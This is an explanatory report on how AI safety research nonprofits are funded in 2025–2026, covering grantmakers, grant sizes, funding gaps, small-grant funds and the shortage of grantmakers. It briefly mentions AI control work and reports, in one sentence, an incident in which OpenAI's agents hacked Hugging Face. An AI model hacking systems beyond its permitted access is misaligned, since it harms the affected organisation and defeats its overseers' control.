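# Funding gaps at AI safety research nonprofits

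## Who pays for AI safety research at nonprofits

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure their dangers. It is distinct from policy work and advocacy, though some organisations do both. Many of the researchers work at AI companies, and the rest work at universities or independent nonprofits. Few of these nonprofits have much to sell, so they depend on gifts, mostly from people who made fortunes in technology. The gifts usually pass through a grantmaker, a person or organisation that assesses proposals and either decides which to fund or advises a donor on the decision.

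Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

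Organisations still appeal for money. Zvi Mowshowitz, an assessor for a smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he found more strong applicants that year than the year before, many of them growing past what the fund could support. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient published a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with the names of five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Another reader then pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. By September Alexander had told his readers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered". Whether these statements conflict depends on what each writer means by a shortage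 and on how money gets from donors to researchers.

### What the money buys

Redwood Research, one of the better-known groups, works on AI control, which involves safeguards meant to hold even when a model is working against the people who run it. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, also helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Epoch AI measures how fast AI systems are improving and publishes the data. FAR.AI studies how to make advanced systems more trustworthy and runs programmes for newcomers to the field.

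Most AI safety research nonprofits budget first for salaries, then for renting the specialised processors on which researchers train and test models, and then for overheads such as offices, accounting, insurance and payroll taxes. According to tax returns from the early 2020s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly mathematical work, spent about 1.6 times its wage bill in total, while Redwood, which runs experiments, spent 3.3 times. If each researcher costs about twice their gross salary, which is a reasonable middle value, employing ten at $200,000 each costs $4 million a year.

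Spending on pay and computing, the two big expenses, is rising. Coefficient Giving's chief executive noted in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some safety staff at AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year, and Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher pay and more computing. A grant that paid for ten researchers in 2023 probably pays for fewer today.

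An organisation's runway is the number of months it can operate on the cash it holds. A group with $900,000 that spends $150,000 a month has a runway of six months. The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. An organisation can spend general support on anything within its mission, whereas a project grant pays only for the work it names, which may not include the bookkeeper's salary. Coefficient Giving's technical team says in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), that it gives general support to organisations such as FAR.AI and Redwood and project grants to academics and independent researchers.

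### From a donor to an organisation

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose wealth began with Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's private foundation, Good Ventures, and more in donor-advised funds. A donor who gives to a donor-advised fund can't take the money back and gets an immediate tax deduction, but can wait years before recommending grants from it.

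Tuna and Moskovitz fund Good Ventures with money from Facebook stock. A grantmaker at Coefficient investigates an organisation, writes up the case for a grant and gets a colleague's approval. Coefficient then recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which pays it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's own record, lists a September 2025 recommendation of $28,675,000 over three years for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. That is about $9.6 million a year, which FAR.AI spends on salaries and computing. FAR.AI's announcement of its funding for the year, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names several other supporters, but this grant accounts for most of the total.

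Donors without their own staff can rely on outside advice. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving plans for rich individuals and recommends grants, which the donors make directly to the organisations. It also collects donations in funds and decides itself how to spend them. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations.

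In regranting, a donor or a platform such as Manifund gives a sum to a chosen individual, who makes grants from it on his or her own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, instead uses a method called the "S-process", in which a panel of assessors state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant and an algorithm divides the money. A new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened the same method to other donors in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators get 2% of the money that goes through them and the platform takes 3%, which leaves the organisation about 95 cents of each dollar that bears both fees.

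All these routes need an organisation to receive the money. Where none exists, a funder can use active grantmaking, which means identifying work that should exist and recruiting someone to start it instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders on this model, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a member of Coefficient's technical team objects to the common picture of grantmaking as sorting through a pile of proposals.

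Tax status affects how easily a nonprofit can get funding. In the United States, gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation are tax-deductible, but the organisation can do only a little lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. Foundations and donor-advised funds find it much simpler to give to a 501(c)(3), and technical research groups usually take that form because they have little need to lobby. A newly formed group may not have this status yet, and getting it takes time.

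Groups without charitable status usually receive grants through fiscal sponsorship. An established charity accepts the grant, holds the money and keeps the accounts for the group, usually in return for a percentage. Often it also employs the staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, has separate columns for the organisation and the "Receiving Charity". Charities can also stand between a funder and a university. For example, Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for InterACT, a university laboratory. The same grant list has $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a small research organisation.

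### The main funders

The table combines funders' figures with an unofficial count of the field, compiled in mid-2026 from grant lists, job advertisements and other public sources. "Est." marks estimates from that count. Averages are total funding divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Usual grant | Takes applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Over $1B, same scope | Technical team: under $0.8M on average; some grants exceed $20M | Yes, and recruits founders |
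| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50M, all catastrophic risks | Est. $350M | About $0.6M on average in its Frontier AI Fund | Mainly advises donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M, about $29M of it for AI | $20–40M | About $0.4M on average | Yes, in rounds |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Est. $30M | $100M | $100,000 to $2M in a joint call | Through occasional calls |
| Schmidt Sciences | Est. $10M | Est. $20M | About $0.4M on average | Through calls, mainly for academics |
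| OpenAI Foundation | Est. nothing for AI safety | At least $1B for all causes; est. $250M for AI safety | No pattern yet | No open call by mid-2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Est. $10M a year | No figure | No figure | No standing call |
| Manifund | Est. $6M | Est. $6M | About $26,000 on average | Yes, publicly |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Est. $3M a year | No figure | $5,000 to $200,000 | Yes, with possible delays |

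Coefficient gives most of the money in this list. Grant sizes matter as much as the totals, because a researcher who needs $30,000 for four months of work would look to the funders in the bottom two rows. A few newer sources also make small grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making quick grants in 2026, and the platform grantmaking.ai opened a round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised in July.

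Several of the estimates are less certain than they appear. The count includes $35 million for AI safety from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million across all causes, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million to AI and the rest to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other causes. The count also includes $10 million a year for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to fill urgent gaps quickly. That figure is the $30 million the fund has raised since 2023 divided by three, and the fund has not reported how much it has paid out.

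Longview's funding is harder to estimate. The count has it directing more than $60 million in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives "over $50 million". The lower figure may date from before the year's last gifts, and it covers more than AI, since Longview also has a nuclear programme. The $350 million for 2026 is an extrapolation, not a plan. It doubles the growth in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year, so one very large gift in the spring could make it misleading.

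The OpenAI Foundation is the biggest unknown in the table. This nonprofit controls OpenAI, holds a stake in it worth around $130 billion, and plans to grant at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $1 billion has to cover life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, the safety of young users and the safety of models. Nobody outside the foundation knows how much will reach technical research, so the count's $250 million is little more than a guess. There is also little past giving to base an estimate on. The foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits in 2025. In 2024 it granted about $7.6 million in total, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. An earlier pledge of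 $25 billion had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

Adding up the column for 2025 would also count some dollars twice, because funders fund one another. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons got part of its starting money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom are already in the table under one name or another. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15.96 million in general support in October 2024. Both organisations can report such money if Longview passes it on as grants, but not if Longview spends it on its own staff. The overlap is small for the field as a whole, but it can be a large part of a minor fund's budget. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy,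 so a small group that applies to both is relying partly on the same donor.

### What Coefficient Giving's totals include

Published figures for Coefficient's AI grants in 2025 range from $130 million to about $400 million. They are mostly compatible because they cover different things.

By the narrowest measure, which counts only technical research, Coefficient's technical team made grants worth $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and the number of grants passed 200. Lower figures for the same work are forecasts or roundings. The team expected "more than $130 million" when it advertised for staff in November 2025, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship on the team, gives "$150M+". A figure of about $140 million is too low for the full year.

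The $351 million also includes security and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the work. If both totals define technical research the same way, these additions come to about $194 million, more than the research itself. For example, MATS, a well-known programme that trains researchers under mentors, got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project of some students, and now takes around 100 scholars at a time. Kairos, which supports university groups and incubates new organisations, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Such grants may eventually produce more safety research, but they do not pay for a research nonprofit's computing this year.

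The unofficial count of about $400 million is the sum of the public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. It includes governance and policy work, and perhaps a few grants unrelated to AI, but omits any grants Coefficient does not publish. The public list looks incomplete because it contains only 226 grants, while the technical team alone reports more than 200 and Coefficient has separate teams for governance and policy, urgent special projects, and capacity building. The true total for all AI work may well be higher than $400 million.

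The figure of $1 billion has referred to at least four different things. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its plan for AI giving in 2026 grew during the year. In a March letter, the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically. A Coefficient hiring notice that spring gave a figure of around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. In May, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. The latest figure, over $1 billion, covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and excludes more than $150 million for biosecurity.

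Commitments, though, can cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. Coefficient commits about $138 million in total, which the two organisations spend at about $58 million a year. A further $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. If the year's total includes all three grants, they make up well over a quarter of the first billion. A five-person group awaiting renewal may therefore get no more money than usual in a record year for commitments.

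### Three things called a funding gap

A funding gap is the difference between what an organisation needs for a stated plan and period and what it holds or has been promised. Fundraising appeals often leave the plan, the period or both vague, so people use "funding gap" for situations that need different remedies.

In the first of these situations, cash runs out before a renewal arrives. If the group with six months of runway has a funder that needs eight months to decide, it has to borrow, cut pay or let people go for two months, even if it then receives a generous grant and its income covers its costs over the full year. A faster decision, a larger reserve or a longer grant would prevent this, but more money in the funder's account would not. Muehlhauser concedes that this happens. He says one reason organisations that Coefficient rates well still have gaps is that some are waiting for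 renewal or expansion and the staff cannot get to them soon.

A group may also never find a funder for its budget, often because its proposal falls below the funding bar, the expected good per dollar that a funder requires. Funders decline proposals below the bar even when they think them worthwhile. Coefficient's global health teams require a grant to produce a thousand units of benefit, by their own accounting, per dollar spent. In technical AI safety the judgement is less mechanical, and Coefficient says it relies significantly on the views of individual grantmakers. It expects "to keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", and Muehlhauser lists organisations that could use more money well, but not well enough to clear the bar. Whether someone calls this a shortage depends on where they think the bar should be.

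The remaining case is an expansion that nobody has paid for. Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation could spend well, beyond what it already has. Few AI safety groups publish separate figures for continuing and expanding, but Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that works on American shipping law, does. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces its fundraising letter. With $250,000, Balsa can carry on mostly as it is and hire a part-time editor. With $650,000, it can grow as fast as it thinks realistic over twelve months. A national security analyst and an economist would cost about $150,000 each, a part-time legislative drafter $80,000 and the editor $40,000. A donor who saw only the headline figure would think Balsa was $650,000 short, although it needs less than $250,000 to survive.

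The extra $10 million for each of Alexander's five organisations is the same kind of gap as Balsa's larger figure, and so are the gaps of most of the applicants Mowshowitz saw outgrowing the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Such gaps can widen even as giving rises, because a funder that urges its grantees to plan bigger also increases the amount they still have to raise. Muehlhauser's point about timing also applies. An organisation may have only recently become able to use more money, and Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.

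Some organisations appeal for donations even though they have no budget shortfall. A group may want a second or third donor to avoid depending on Coefficient, and Muehlhauser notes that money from elsewhere is scarcer. It may also be seeking matching funds. Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered some recipients pledges that pay out in proportion to what they raise from others (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). These recipients have good reason to ask the public for money even in a year when their budgets are already safe.

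## The view that small organisations are short of money

Few people who say that small groups are short of money think the whole field is, and their complaint is about the size of grants. Matt Brooks and colleagues made this case in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), while they were building a public database of AI safety projects that need money. They expected billions of dollars to reach the field, but they expected Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to absorb much of it, because established funders are good at making large grants and renewing grants to people they know. That leaves a "massive long tail" of independent researchers, new groups and smaller projects that fall below these funders' threshold or outside their networks. New donors can't easily fill the gap, because outsiders can't tell whether a project is already funded or needs $30,000 to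 survive another quarter.

In August 2026, EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that people who want to start something new have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. According to EA Funds, "a first $25k grant is often the difference between a pilot running or not", but many institutional funders don't make grants that small. Someone who can't get the money in time may take a PhD place or an ordinary job instead.

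Both groups were raising money for small grants when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the need. The leaders of Timaeus, a small group, took a similar view of funders and responded by leaving to start a larger organisation. In June 2026 they announced that they were founding Resolution with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The founders expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones, and they acknowledged a "large-org funding advantage" over groups like Timaeus.

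### The fixed cost of assessing a grant

For a grant of any size, a grantmaker has to understand the project, research the people involved, check that the payment is legal, write up the case and get a colleague's agreement. A bigger grant takes longer, but not in proportion to the money.

Suppose a grantmaker spends 20 hours assessing a $50,000 grant and 100 hours assessing a $10 million grant. The grantmaker gives out $2,500 per hour of work on the small grant and $100,000 per hour on the large one, which is forty times as much. With 1,500 hours a year for assessments, the grantmaker could make 75 of the small grants, totalling $3.75 million, or 15 of the large ones, totalling $150 million.

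The main obstacle to the small grant is that assessing it takes 20 hours the grantmaker could spend on something else. The grantmaker's salary matters less. At $150 an hour, the assessment costs $3,000, or 6% of the grant's value, which many funders would accept. Suppose the funder's bar is one unit of good per dollar, meaning that it can always find a use for its money at that rate, and the large grant would produce 1.2 units per dollar. Making the large grant then gains 0.2 units on each of ten million dollars, or 20,000 units per hour of assessment. The small grant would have to produce nine units per dollar to gain as much per hour. A funder with plenty of money and too little staff time will therefore pass over small projects that it would rate well above its bar if it looked at them.

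The difference between funders in money moved per hour of staff time is probably much less than forty to one. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an unofficial survey of the field's funders, put the Long-Term Future Fund's historical giving at around $6 million a year in small grants. The fund's part-time managers together did about one full-time job, which at 1,800 working hours a year comes to about $3,300 per staff hour. The November edition (Manifund, 2026) counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams. If they commit $1 billion this year, they move about $13,000 per staff hour, or four times as much. The comparison is rough because Coefficient's commitments can cover several years and its staff also work on strategy and policy, but a fourfold difference is still a strong reason to look at large proposals first.

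Legal work can make a small grant even less attractive. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that many of the most exciting grants were legally awkward, for example because they funded individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy. Many of them took "disproportionate time" and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time the lead became less willing to consider such grants.

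Coefficient's explanation that even good projects can fall below its bar may be true of many small ones. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, so a careful assessor could reasonably turn down almost any one of them. But the bar explains a refusal only if someone has looked at the project. A project that nobody examined because it was too small could be above or below the bar, and the applicant usually can't tell which.

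Supporters of small grants can also answer that a project's value includes what it may grow into. MATS, for example, began as a student side project. EA Funds argues that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made the small early ones. This is true, but it doesn't show that the typical small grant is worth making, because people remember only the groups that grew.

### Coefficient's larger grants

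In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved further towards large grants. By early September, most of the grants above $20 million that it had ever made for global catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI, dated from that year. According to Manifund, the public list for Coefficient's main AI fund has 189 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.7 million, and 75 for 2026 so far, averaging about $3.2 million. The 2026 average could still rise or fall, because Coefficient often adds grants to the list months late. The list also omits some of the largest grants, including those to Resolution and Redwood.

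The biggest grant of all went to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of it is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient, Resolution's only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. A couple of months after the launch, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It aims for 40 to 80 within two years. The grant is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its whole existence, from 2017 to 2026, which was just under $35 million across more than 820 grants.

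There are reasons to make a grant like this besides the fixed cost of assessment. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, which takes a lot of computing power. It also wants access to the most advanced models, which AI companies may refuse to share with outsiders whose security is weak. One large organisation can pay for good security once, while ten small ones would each have to pay for it or do without. The founders also think that researchers with different approaches will solve more of one another's problems if they work in the same building and talk every day.

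Small groups also duplicate overheads such as operations staff. If ten groups of five people each employ someone to run operations, at a full cost of $200,000 a year, they spend $2 million a year in total. One organisation of fifty might need only four such people, for $800,000. These figures are invented, but a funder who believed something like them could prefer one large group to ten small ones even if assessing grants took no time.

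This argument is weaker for groups that need little computing and no special access to models. Some small groups already share overheads through a fiscal sponsor. Large organisations also have disadvantages. Resolution's founders credit small teams with focus, distinct cultures and little time lost to coordination, and they hope to keep these advantages by letting a handful of research directors choose their own staff and direction.

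Resolution may also make things harder for smaller organisations. Its founders say that experienced researchers who could start new organisations are already scarce, and that Resolution may be recruiting the same people. They don't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, so those researchers will have to start their careers elsewhere. To partly offset this, the founders have promised to advocate for smaller groups with funders, and Coefficient's grant includes a small budget for regranting, part of it for alignment research outside Resolution.

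### Funds for small applicants

Several funds specialise in grants that large funders find too small. The table shows their position at the start of November 2026. Most of the figures come from Manifund, one of these funds.

| Fund | Usual grant | Given in 2025 | Given in 2026 so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Up to $20,000 for quick grants; up to $200,000 for career changes and new projects | Almost nothing | About $9.1M in about 1,250 grants | Open and growing fast |
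| Manifund | Up to $500,000; about $42,000 per project on average | $6M in 144 grants | $7.05M to about 167 projects | Open; all proposals public |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $100,000 among grants it makes through Manifund | Est. $15M | Est. $25–40M for the full year | Active, but no open application |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | $1.2M in 20 grants | $0.7–1.5M | Closed in August |
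| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Did not exist | No grants published | Open; replies slower than usual |

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be the obvious place for an individual or a new group to apply. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5–6 million, but only 20 in 2025. In April 2026 the fund announced that it was in transition and looking for new leadership, and in August its managers decided to close it. The outgoing lead gave several reasons besides the legal friction, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that the niche was less empty than in 2017 because other grantmakers had since set up programmes that make many grants. About $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons.

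Another $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and hopes to raise several times its starting money. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page invites applications at any time. The fund aims to answer in six to eight weeks, though according to its form, waits are longer at the moment. Nearly three months after the launch, none of its grants were public, so applicants could not yet see whom it supported or how quickly. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had not yet evaluated it.

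BlueDot has filled much of the gap, largely with Coefficient's money. In 2025, Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, Coefficient also handed over its own programme of grants for people changing careers, along with money to help run it. Each assessment takes a fixed amount of work, which Coefficient avoids repeating by investigating one organisation that then makes hundreds of small grants. BlueDot has also reduced the work involved in each application. Its quick grants take about 15 minutes to apply for, and applicants hear back in five days on average.

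BlueDot's average grant is only about $7,000, and some of the money pays for travel, events and work on biosecurity. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, even BlueDot's largest grant would employ one for only six months. BlueDot can help people enter the field or try out an idea, but it can't support an established research group.

Manifund makes somewhat larger grants. Anyone can post a proposal on its website, and donors or regrantors can fund it within days. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, also runs the Falcon Fund. In September that fund renewed its call for proposals with $500,000 to give, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000. Brooks and colleagues also ran their $1 million round with Manifund, which funded 33 projects at about $30,000 each. They had hoped to keep giving about $1 million a month if the round went well, but by November they had not announced another.

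The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund probably gives more than the other funds in the table combined, but outsiders know little about it. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has about one full-time employee. It has made more than 150 grants. Only some go through Manifund, which publicly lists 28 for 2026, worth $2.77 million. One database puts the fund's total giving at $47 million, well above the roughly $30 million it has reported raising, though the lower figure may be out of date. The fund has no application form, so a small group's best chance is to post a proposal on Manifund, where Zhang may see it.

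The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is a newer source of funding. The technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September with €50 million to give over three to seven years. It supports individuals and young organisations anywhere in the world. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to respond within 21 days.

More money has therefore been available for small grants in 2026, even though the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The funds in the table gave about $7 million in 2025 and about $17 million in the first ten months of 2026, excluding the Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose totals are too uncertain to add. However, most of the increase came from BlueDot's very small grants, and the $17 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

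A research group of five people, with a budget of perhaps $2 million a year, is too big for most of these funds, but the fixed work of assessing an application is less of an obstacle. A grantmaker who spends 60 hours on a $1 million grant gives out about $17,000 per hour of work, nearly seven times as much as with the $50,000 grant. Funders that make grants of several hundred thousand dollars have also expanded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round for 2026, well above the $20–40 million it had planned for the year, and its average grant was about $550,000. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, up from the $15–25 million it originally planned. Not all of this money is for technical research, but much more is available to a group of this size than a year ago.

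If such a group still can't raise its budget, the size of its request is probably not the main reason. Funders may have judged its work to be below their bar, or they may not have reviewed it yet. Brooks and colleagues make the case for small projects, but they think the field's biggest bottleneck is the capacity of its grantmakers rather than money.

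## The view that too few people assess grants

The argument that AI safety has too few grantmakers comes most often from grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He thought most of that money was held up because very few people could find and vet places to spend it. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he thought, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

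Jake Mendel made a similar case for technical research in late 2025, in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. Coefficient's technical team then had only three people investigating grants. Julian Hazell, who left Muehlhauser's team in early 2026, wrote that he had regularly seen the team reject plausibly good proposals, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them properly. He also thought donors would give more if more people could advise them. Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project has made the same complaint from outside Coefficient. Other major funders have made it too, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide for people considering a career in grantmaking.

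Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs when they wrote, and Hazell was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from one organisation and people close to it. Still, it is embarrassing for a funder to admit rejecting good proposals for lack of time, and Hazell had already left when he described it.

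### How many grantmakers there are

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The total would rise to between 70 and 90 if it included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. If 30 to 60 people gave out $1 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

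That roughly matches the lower end of Muehlhauser's forecast for a new hire. However, Coefficient Giving said in its notice for the spring 2026 hiring round that its grantmakers each moved an average of more than $10 million a year, though many moved far more in their first year. That average covers biosecurity as well as AI. 80,000 Hours thinks a junior grantmaker at another funder probably wouldn't reach $30 million.

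All these figures measure the money a grantmaker handles, which is more than the amount that would go unspent without that grantmaker. A colleague might have made some of the same grants, and according to Muehlhauser, the lack of a grantmaker usually delays grants by a year. For a small group with six months of funding left, a year's delay may be as bad as a refusal.

The figure of three for the technical team is now out of date. According to Coefficient's staff profiles, Matt MacDermott and Aidan Ewart joined in January 2026, and Erin Robertson joined in May. With Max Nadeau, the team has at least four grantmakers. MATS also lists Mendel as a technical grantmaker, but his Coefficient profile now puts him on a different team, for projects that matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. Coefficient's AI teams have 43 people in total. That count includes support staff, but it suggests that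 Hazell's estimate for the whole world is now somewhat low.

Marcus Abramovitch, the regrantor who runs the Falcon Fund, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He assumed that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that about 50 of them were grantmakers, which makes 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

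A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio left out people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and thought that if money was plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps do the work themselves. His calculation is a useful check on the claim of an extreme shortage, but it can't settle the question without an estimate of how long each grant takes. A grantmaker might spend little time on three established organisations but a year on three that don't exist yet.

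### Applications, renewals and new organisations

Answering applications takes a lot of time because most never become grants. 80,000 Hours says a single call for proposals might bring in 500 projects. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient first asked applicants for a short form, which took about an hour, and aimed to reply within three weeks. Promising applicants then wrote a full proposal, and Coefficient took up to three more weeks to decide whether to assign someone to investigate. The grantmaker and the applicant could still change the plan and budget after that.

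Renewals can be much quicker, since the grantmaker already knows the people and has seen their work. Some take longer because the grantmaker also gives advice on strategy or helps with an important hire. For example, one of Coefficient's grantmakers worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent problems in information security, and Heron's new programmes address those problems.

Muehlhauser says that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than applications or renewals do. The grantmaker has to work out what the field lacks, outline a project to supply it, find a founder, persuade that person to take it on, and help them get started. Muehlhauser wanted dozens of such projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements about AI, and more specialised outside auditors.

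Suppose a grantmaker needs 60 hours to renew a $10 million grant, and 600 hours to find a founder and set up a new organisation with $3 million. The renewal moves about $167,000 per hour of work, and the new organisation $5,000. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, a funder that only wanted to spend its money would stick to renewals. The reason to do active grantmaking is that the established organisation might have found the money elsewhere, whereas the new one wouldn't have existed.

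An ordinary application can also turn into active grantmaking. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for the computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to work on formal verification (mathematically proving that software does what it is supposed to do). Gross and Agrawal later founded a startup, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel chose this example for a recruitment post, so we can't infer from it how often such conversations lead nowhere.

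The extra work makes it harder for people to apply in the usual way. Coefficient Giving closed its governance call on 25 January 2026, though it had originally hoped to keep it open indefinitely. According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient expected its governance funding to keep growing but wanted staff to spend more of their time finding and filling gaps themselves. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have had enough people to do both. The call also covered technical work such as evaluating models and protecting their weights from theft.

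The technical team had a similar problem. In a late-2025 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said more staff could let it reopen its call for technical proposals, perhaps permanently, and investigate more of the promising ones instead of "having to aggressively triage". When the call is closed, a small group needs to already know a grantmaker or happen to fit a gap Coefficient has identified to get funding. Project Tailwind was still open in the autumn, but it is meant for people founding something ambitious, so it is little help to an existing group that wants to pay its five researchers for another year.

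It is unclear whether active grantmaking is worth it. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July, thought that Coefficient had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so hiring more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects. He expected that to be hard, and hadn't seen evidence that it worked well enough. Another commenter, Buhl, had done some work helping new organisations start, and found that starting one oneself was usually more effective than getting other people to start a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and anyone good enough to carry it out is probably already doing something useful.

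Muehlhauser reports strong success, much of it with founders from outside Coefficient's immediate networks, but he doesn't say how many attempts failed. Coefficient said in its spring notice that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate, while Muehlhauser wrote a few weeks later that many of the most important gaps lacked good applications. Both can be true if popular areas attract many proposals and others attract none, but reading applications faster would help only in the popular areas.

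### Why hiring is slow

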